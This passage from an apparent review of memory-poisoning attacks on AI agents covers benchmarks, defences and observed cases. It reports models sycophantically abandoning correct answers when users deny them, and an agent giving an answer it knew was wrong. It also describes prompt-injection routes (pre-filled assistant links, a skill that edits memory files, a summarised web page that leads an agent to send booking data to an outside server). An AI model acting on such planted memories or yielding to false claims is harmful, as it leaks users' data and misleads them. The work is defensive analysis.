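A changed answer is not a contradiction, because the two answers come from separate runs with different memories and the agent never held both at once. The new answer may also be correct. Phi-3 changed 20 of its 58 answers on cybersecurity, but 23 of the 58 were wrong to begin with, so some of the changes could be corrections. GPT-5.4 mini started out about 99% correct, so a change would nearly always be a mistake. The experiment did not include a second run with a clean memory, which would have measured how many answers change by chance.

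The description of the attack covers both inserting a false memory and overwriting a true one, but the results don't separate the two, so they can't show which does more harm.

The low rates for the two GPT models are only mildly reassuring. A model can use what it learned in training to counter a false memory about a subject it knows, but its training doesn't cover personal details such as when Mara is seeing her dentist.

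In another test, an attacker responded to the agent's first answer with feedback pushing it towards option C, and the agent then answered again. The share of C answers rose by at most 1.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 mini, and by 12.1 points with Phi-3 on cybersecurity. This attack works inside a conversation, like a false claim about what the agent said before.

### False claims about earlier conversations

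*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing such claims against a persistent memory. It includes 200 questions, built from the LoCoMo conversations, that refer to plausible but false versions of a user's memories. The agent should reject the false memory. A judge model scored each reply from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for complete resistance. The table shows the average scores multiplied by 100.

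| Model | No memory | With one of four memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0 to 17.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.8 | 16.7 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.9 | 18.5 to 25.8 |

Every memory system tested made every model worse at rejecting false memories, even though an agent with a record of the conversation could look up what was said. The search probably finds records that resemble the false claim, and the model treats the resemblance as confirmation. For example, if Mara has an appointment on Tuesday but asks whether the agent remembers her Thursday appointment, it may find the Tuesday one and say yes.

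Gemini's low score without any memory is also striking, since the model went along with events it had no record of. These scores are averages on a scale, so they can't be converted into the share of false claims the models accepted or flagged. A score of 20 could mean full resistance in a fifth of replies or weak resistance in all of them.

Other benchmarks ask about false details to see whether an agent notices a conflict with its memory. *HaluMem* (2025) includes questions with a wrong premise that the system should spot and correct before answering. *OmniMemBench* (2026) includes statements with a made-up detail, a real detail moved to the wrong session, or an event at the wrong time, and the agent has to compare several sessions to find the error. Both involve persistent memory, but because the false detail is in the question, they test whether an agent sticks to a correct memory, not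 whether it notices that two of its own records disagree.

No published test seems to isolate a false claim about what the assistant said in an earlier session. The closest evidence comes from tests within a single conversation, with no persistent memory, in which the user denies an answer the model has just given.

*Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) tests whether models abandon correct answers about videos when a user denies them. After the denial, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 61.0%, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 65.8% to 23.7%. The sycophancy rate, roughly the share of correct answers that a model gave up, was 8.7% for Gemini and 64.0% for Qwen. When the researchers removed the randomness from the models' replies, the rates were 5.4% and 50.8%, so chance explains only a small part of the reversals. In *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025),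 Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.6% on a visual mathematics test and lost 35.4 points after the user denied its answers.

These reversal rates are probably weak evidence of how a model responds to false claims about earlier sessions. Within a conversation, the model can see its earlier answer word for word and still abandon it. Across sessions it has only its notes, which may not cover what it said, so it could be easier to persuade. But an agent that checks its notes first can use them to dispute a false claim. A test would need three versions of each probe, in which the memory confirms the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention the subject.

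A test for induced contradiction could borrow from two studies of single conversations. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes the same false statement to different sources, to separate deference to the user from a general tendency to accept whatever is in the prompt. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examines whether a model returns to the right answer after the user withdraws a false claim. If the agent has persistent memory, the tester should also check whether that memory was corrected, because the agent may apologise to the user and still keep the false claim stored.

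An agent can also recognise the right answer and still give a wrong one. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory of past arithmetic problems had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. On a new problem, it doubled the correct result, 61, to get 122. It then recognised that the answer should be 61 but applied the doubling anyway. A scorer who looked only at the final answer would record an error and miss the contradiction in the reasoning.

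### Telling a change of mind from an attack

Hossain and colleagues built CAPTURE to tell a genuine change of preference from an attack. When a new statement conflicts with a stored preference, the system looks at the history of that preference as well as the source and timing of the statement. It then chooses one of six actions:

- keep the old preference
- add the new one
- limit the old one to a particular setting
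- replace the old one
- quarantine the new claim, so that it can't affect answers unless later evidence supports it
- ask the user

The researchers also proved a limit on simpler methods. Suppose a rule considers only where a claim came from and how long ago the agent last had support for the old preference. Let *a* be the share of attacks that the rule accepts, *r* the share of genuine changes that it rejects, and *d* a measure of how different attacks and genuine changes look on those two features, from 0 for identical to 1 for never alike. Then:

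a + r ≥ 1 − d

The estimate of *d* was 0.335 on a set of attacks paired with similar genuine changes, so the rates of accepted attacks and rejected genuine changes must add up to at least 1 − *d*, or 66.5%. A filter that accepted claims only from the user's own messages let in 20.8% of attacks and rejected 45.6% of genuine changes, a total of about the estimated limit. A stricter or looser rule could trade one kind of error for the other, but it couldn't lower the total. Using the history can help because it gives the system more information.

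The table compares CAPTURE with other methods. The contradiction column comes from HorizonBench, an independent benchmark of 360 simulated users whose preferences change over about six months.

| Method | Contradictions resolved, no attacks | Genuine updates followed | Researchers' own attacks | Outsiders' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 58% | 85.7% | 51.6% | 50.4% |
| Replace old record with new | 65% | 81.5% | 34.8% | 37.1% |
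| Accept only the user's messages | 50% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 68% | 82.1% | 15.9% | 22.5% |
| CAPTURE | 72% | 83.5% | 11.5% | 18.3% |

The contradiction column shows how often each method resolved a conflict in a history without attacks. This differs from the contradiction rate defined earlier, and it doesn't measure how well CAPTURE handles planted contradictions. The simpler model came close on most measures, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on labelled examples of changes and attacks.

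The last column comes from twelve outsiders, who wrote 20 attacks each. Four were security researchers who work on language models, four were graduate researchers in related fields, and four were experienced red-teamers. They knew that the target was a personalised memory system and which false preference to plant, but they saw neither CAPTURE nor its replies. Their 18.3% success rate (95% interval 14.0% to 23.1%) is a better guide to CAPTURE's security than the 11.5% from the study's own attacks, because a system trained on one set of generated examples may do unusually well on similar ones. The worst case is higher still, because the outsiders got no feedback. Attacks that adapted to CAPTURE succeeded more often, and against them CAPTURE was no more secure than the filter that accepts only the user's messages.

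### Stored claims that haven't acted yet

The 11.5% includes only false claims that changed a response. In the same test, 18.8% of the 192 attempts (about 36) left a false claim in memory where a search could find it. About 22 of those claims changed a response.

The other 14 or so aren't necessarily harmless, because each test history had only 12 to 20 turns, and a false claim that had no effect by the end might have had one later. CAPTURE lowers its confidence in claims as they age, but only slowly for those it classifies as stable preferences. The 18.8% figure is more useful for deciding how often to clean a memory, and the 11.5% figure for estimating the immediate harm.

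There was a similar gap for genuine changes. CAPTURE made 88.2% of them available for later answers but followed only 83.5%. A safety check on the replies caused some of this gap, since turning the check off raised the share followed to 87.5%.

### Asking the user

CAPTURE asks a question when it finds no action clearly better than the rest, and is limited to one question per twelve interactions. It asked in 7.8% of interactions. Of these questions, 79% were needed, and it asked in 70% of the cases that needed a question. Without the option to ask, the attack success rate was 5.0 percentage points higher and the share of genuine updates the system followed was 3.6 points lower.

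Questions escape the limit on simple rules because they bring in new information. Under the researchers' assumptions, asking is worthwhile when

κ + ε < e

where *e* is the chance of a wrong decision without asking, ε is the chance that the user's answer is wrong, and κ is the cost of the interruption, measured as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. If the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong about Mara's appointment, and Mara's answers are wrong 8% of the time, it should ask as long as the interruption costs less than 22% of what a mistake would.

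The 8% matches the error rate of the study's simulated users, whose answers were 92% accurate. The researchers assume that an attacker can't influence the answer. Real users may be less careful, especially if the question repeats the attacker's claim and they only have to click "yes".

Motwani tested a system that required a simulated user's confirmation before it acted on untrusted records, and varied how careful that user was. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every false value. When the user approved half of them, 15.3% of attacks succeeded on Llama 4 Maverick, which often proposed untrusted values, but none succeeded on three of the other models. The protection also took up the user's time. When there were no attacks, the assistant completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, 3 to 14 percentage points fewer than with no defence.

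### Checking a record before saving it

In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) tried an automatic check that doesn't involve the user. They focused mainly on mistakes the memory writer makes by itself, such as recording the wrong graduation year, but the same check might stop a planted claim.

Before saving a fact, the system asks a language model how strongly the available text supports it, from 0 (contradicted) through 0.5 (unclear) to 1 (fully supported). It asks K times and averages the scores:

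p = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The recommended setting uses five scores and saves the fact if *p* is at least 0.7.

The researchers tested the check on facts from two sets of long conversations, LoCoMo and Multi-Session Chat (MSC). For each true fact, they made a false copy with one detail changed, such as the country someone had moved from. The table shows how many false facts the check stopped and how many true ones it wrongly rejected. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

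| Model | LoCoMo: false facts stopped | LoCoMo: true facts rejected | MSC: false facts stopped | MSC: true facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 19 of 41 | 3 of 41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 41 | 3 of 41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 15 of 41 | 2 of 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 23 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

(Gemma and Scout used a threshold that rises as the memory fills up.)

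The check was strict on LoCoMo and lenient on MSC. Zhang and Li explain that facts in MSC are stated outright, while evidence for those in LoCoMo is often implied or spread over many turns. That doesn't fully explain the rejections, because the researchers had put every true fact into the memory before testing it, so the check was rejecting facts that the memory already contained.

Half of the facts in these tests were false, a far larger share than an ordinary agent would encounter. If only 10 facts in 1,000 were false, the check would stop 7 of them at the Qwen rates for LoCoMo and reject about 416 true ones, or 59 for every false one it stopped. At the MSC rates, it would still reject about 16 true facts for every false one it stopped.

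The check's effect on answers is hard to judge. On an artificial benchmark with short, clear texts, it removed nearly all the false facts and raised the F1 score for later answers from 0.474 to 0.840. On the real conversations, the score rose only from 0.227 to 0.230 on LoCoMo and from 0.338 to 0.356 on MSC. But the true facts were in the memory whether or not the check accepted them, so this test couldn't measure the harm from rejecting them. None of these scores measures contradictions in the agent's answers.

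### Three cases that a consistency check can get wrong

A consistency check compares a claim with other text, which may itself be false or out of date. Three versions of Mara's appointment show when this is a problem.

| Case | Already in memory | New claim | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False first record | Nothing about the dentist | A stranger's email says Thursday | No conflict |
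| Consistent false records | Thursday, from a stranger | Another email says Thursday | Support |
| True update | Tuesday, from Mara | Mara moves it to Thursday | A conflict |

If the memory contains nothing about the dentist, the check has to let some unsupported claims through, or the agent could never learn anything new. It could look for support in the source text instead, but the stranger's email fully supports the claim that the appointment is on Thursday. Once that claim is stored, the check may reject Mara's own "Tuesday" because it conflicts with the memory. Zhang and Li didn't test this, since the true fact was always stored first. Motwani found rates of 44% to 100% on five models when the user had given no value, which suggests how exposed an agent is to a false first record.

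Several false records that agree do more damage than one, because they support each other. In the tests by Piehl and colleagues, adding a second false record for each question increased the fall in Mem0's score from 44% to 53% with Llama 3.2. CAPTURE is more resistant to repetition because it requires repeated evidence from the user before it replaces a stable preference. Even so, about a fifth of the successful attacks on it repeated a small change over many turns, which looks much like a person gradually changing their mind. Louck's rule about independent sources would stop a stranger from using one email to support another.

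The ConsistencyGate tests contain no true updates, although these are the most common of the three cases in ordinary use. Every claim that conflicted with the memory was false, so a check that rejected all conflicts would have stopped every false fact. Benchmarks of ordinary memory can have the opposite bias. *PreCoMem* (2026) notes that all 78 update questions in one version of the LongMemEval benchmark pair an old value with the one that replaced it. A system that always accepted the newest value could get all 78 right, but it would also accept a false value from any attacker who wrote last.

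## What has been observed in deployed products

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew how many attacks they had made and could check each result. Nobody has published similar counts of attacks and their results for products in everyday use. The public evidence consists of demonstrations, in which researchers got an attack to work on a real product, and attempts in the wild, in which other people published or sent text meant to change an agent's memory.

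### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

The best-documented attempts to change an assistant's memory in deployed products come from companies promoting themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft described links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, often behind a button for summarising a web page. The prompt includes both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trustworthy source.

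Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the summary of the findings) from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the trend to free tools that generate the buttons, which are marketed as a way to get into an assistant's memory.

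The 50 are different prompts, not emails or victims. Microsoft doesn't report how many people received the links, how many clicked, or how many memories changed. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It does show one success, in which an assistant listed a made-up website among its saved memories as a trusted source, but we can't infer from this how many of the 50 prompts would have worked.

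The researchers looked only at email, so they probably missed many buttons on websites. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, by Reflectiz, a company that sells website monitoring, describes two businesses with such buttons on their live sites. One of the businesses sells software for managing users' consent. Reflectiz didn't measure the effect either. Others have also misreported Microsoft's figures. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently confusing companies with prompts.

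Some publishers deny that these links are attacks. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, by a consultant to food and lifestyle bloggers, argues that clicking one is closer to bookmarking a site, because the user can see the prompt and choose whether to run it. The argument is fair for a button labelled "Remember this site" but much weaker for one that promises only a summary, since the user who clicks it hasn't agreed to a change in memory. The consultant also writes that users can edit the prompt before running it, while Microsoft and Reflectiz describe prompts that run as soon as the user clicks. Both accounts may be right, but about different assistants.

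These links are a problem for defences based on provenance. If Mara clicks one, the company's words enter the conversation as her own message. A memory that recorded who said what would list Mara as the source, and a filter that accepted only the user's messages, like the one Hossain and colleagues tested, would let the claim through. To catch it, the system would have to record that the text came from a link.

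### Add-ons that edit memory files

OpenClaw users can download add-ons, called skills, from a public marketplace. In *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (February 2026), the malware-scanning service VirusTotal described a skill that is presented as a religion for AI. Its installer adds lines to the files that OpenClaw loads in every session, and those lines can remain after the user deletes the skill. The skill's description calls it benign. VirusTotal doesn't say how many people installed it.

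The user runs the installer, and an ordinary program edits the files, so the attack doesn't have to fool a model. A defence that checks what the agent saves would not detect the change. VirusTotal sensibly recommends monitoring the files and reviewing every change to them, as developers do with code.

A larger audit, *ClawdPwned*, examined 2,556 public skills and judged 49 of them (1.9%) likely to be malicious, including one that poisons the agent's memory. VirusTotal describes what seems to be the same skill, and says its mechanism is dangerous but that it appears, for now, to be an art project or social experiment. The number of malicious skills therefore depends partly on how auditors interpret publishers' intentions. The 1.9% also doesn't measure how many people are exposed, since one popular malicious skill could reach more people than the other 48 combined.

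### Demonstrations by researchers

In October 2025, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, showed how web content could reach an agent's long-term memory through a session summary. Unit 42 built a travel assistant that had no customers but ran on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a real service that developers use to create their own agents.

The assistant could book trips and read web pages. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with Amazon's default instructions and had memory turned on. Unit 42 left Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, off. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, including any web pages the assistant had read. The service then loaded the summary into the assistant's instructions for later sessions.

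The attack needed the user to give the assistant a link to a hostile page. In the demonstration, the user asked about a guide to national parks and got a normal answer, but the summary written afterwards contained the attacker's instructions. Days later, the user booked a trip in a new session and saw an ordinary confirmation, while the assistant sent the booking details to an outside server.

Unit 42 discussed the work with Amazon before publishing it. Amazon said that developers could easily reduce the risk by turning on Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails and another built-in check can stop this attack, and says that the attack is not a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. But it reports no runs with those protections on, so the demonstration doesn't show how well they work. Unit 42 also doesn't say how many attempts it took before the attack succeeded.

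The security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is for workplaces, and the consumer version of Copilot. He describes the attacks in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, an account of a conference talk. In the workplace version, a hostile document could add false memories or delete real ones. Many of the experiments above looked only for new records, not deletions. Rehberger also combined a planted memory with a separate flaw, so that Copilot leaked passwords that the user mentioned in later conversations.

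Copilot displayed a small "Memory updated" notice under the user's message. Many users would probably have missed the notice, and it didn't show what had changed, but an attentive user could have opened the settings and found the false memory.

Cisco demonstrated an attack on Claude Code's memory that made the agent give insecure advice in every project, even after the computer restarted. Gadgil and colleagues found that outside text rarely got Claude Code to overwrite its memory files. Both results can be true because a demonstration needs only one success, and the researchers may also have used different attack routes and versions of Claude Code.

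### What vendors changed

After Cisco's report, Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is supposed to get special weight from the model. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls this the right fix for the attack path Cisco had found. Claude Code still loads its notes at the start of each conversation, so the change seems to make the model give a planted note less weight without keeping the note out of memory.

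Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed the memory flaws in December 2025. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) thanked him and two other researchers and described the protections now in Microsoft 365 Copilot:

- A classifier looks for injected instructions and removes them before Copilot saves anything.
- Another check compares each explicit memory write with what the user wanted.
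- The organisation's audit log records when a memory changes.

The second check may not cover memories that Copilot infers on its own, since Microsoft mentions only memories saved by explicit command. Microsoft also doesn't publish how often the protections stop attacks or how often they block genuine memories.

As of 13 April 2026, memory actions left no entries in the audit log, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Embrace The Red. By 22 June, Microsoft was describing a log field that security staff can search. This helps investigators more than users, who still rely on the notice and on a settings page where they can view and delete saved memories. Microsoft advises users to review those memories from time to time. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but this is less reliable because, if the memory no longer includes its source, the assistant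 may answer that the user prefers the company.

Rehberger proposes a stronger change, in which the assistant suggests a memory and waits for approval unless the user's message clearly asks it to remember something. This would expose many silent writes, as long as users read the approval requests.

Fixing one way to attack an assistant's memory doesn't fix the others. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which leaked data after one click. According to PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)*, the researchers also found that a web summary could write malicious instructions into memory, where they remained after a password change. The researchers reported the problem in December 2025, the same month Microsoft told Rehberger that his memory attacks no longer worked. The findings and news of a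 fix became public in August 2026.

The OpenClaw marketplace began screening skills after the findings of February 2026, but between then and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Nobody can calculate how often the screening fails without knowing how many malicious skills it blocked.

Outsiders also struggle to confirm a fix on a hosted product, because the vendor can change the model, the filters or the memory at any time. Rehberger found that Copilot consistently blocked a document that had worked months earlier, and could only guess at the reason. A few failed retries are weak evidence of a fix. If an attack works 20% of the time, five attempts will all fail 33% of the time even without a fix.

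### Confirmed incidents

No public account up to December 2026 seems to identify a person or organisation that was harmed because injected text changed an agent's memory. The 31 companies made real attempts, but Microsoft names no one who received bad advice as a result. Its story of a finance chief who signs a costly contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

Press coverage can make hypothetical attacks look like observed ones. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a traveller whose assistant recommends a fake booking service a month after reading a malicious web page. The story illustrates a warning from the security company Forcepoint, not an observed attack. O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) draws on the same warning.

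### Why sightings don't give a success rate

The table shows what each of the main observations established.

| Case | Who tried it | Did it change memory? | Did it affect a later session? | What nobody has published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in email | 31 companies | Once, in Microsoft's own example | Not measured | Clicks and changed memories |
| OpenClaw "religion" skill | Its publisher | The installer edits the files | Not measured | Installations |
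| Travel assistant on Bedrock | Unit 42 | Yes | Yes | Attempts and failures |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Rehberger | Yes | Yes | Attempts and failures |
| Claude Code | Cisco | Yes | Yes | Attempts and failures |

An exploit success rate needs the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Researchers who give a demonstration usually publish the attack that worked, and may leave out the earlier versions that failed and the products on which nothing worked. In the wild, even the number of successes is unknown, because some victims never notice. Let N be the number of times an attack reaches an agent, p the chance that it changes the memory, and d the chance that someone notices the change and reports it. The expected number of reports is:

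reports = N × p × d

The number of reports alone doesn't show how many attacks were made or how often they succeeded. Ten reports could come from 100 attacks with a 20% success rate if people noticed half of the successes, or from 100,000 attacks with a 1% success rate if people noticed one success in a hundred.

The lack of confirmed incidents is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose attackers had changed 1,000 memories, and each change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming to light. The chance of no reports at all would still be 37%. Silent attacks are unlikely to come to light, so the attacks that defenders should worry about most are also the least likely to be reported. But this doesn't show that hidden victims exist. Perhaps few people clicked the links, or most assistants ignored the request.

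The flagging rate is also missing, because nobody has published a count of the warnings or of the attacks that triggered no warning.

One food site has buttons that send prompts to an AI assistant. Search Engine Land reports that visitors clicked the button for summarising a recipe 745 times and the one for ingredient substitutions 5,416 times. It doesn't report whether the prompts asked the assistant to remember the site, or whether any memory changed.

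Some organisations could now produce better figures. Microsoft has published a search that finds clicks on suspicious assistant links, and Microsoft 365 Copilot now logs changes to memory. A security team could count how many clicks on links to Copilot led to a change, then read the new memories to see which came from the link. Clicks on harmless links could serve as the control. This would measure how often one kind of attack changes memory in one product. It wouldn't cover links that open another company's assistant, unless that company shared its logs too.
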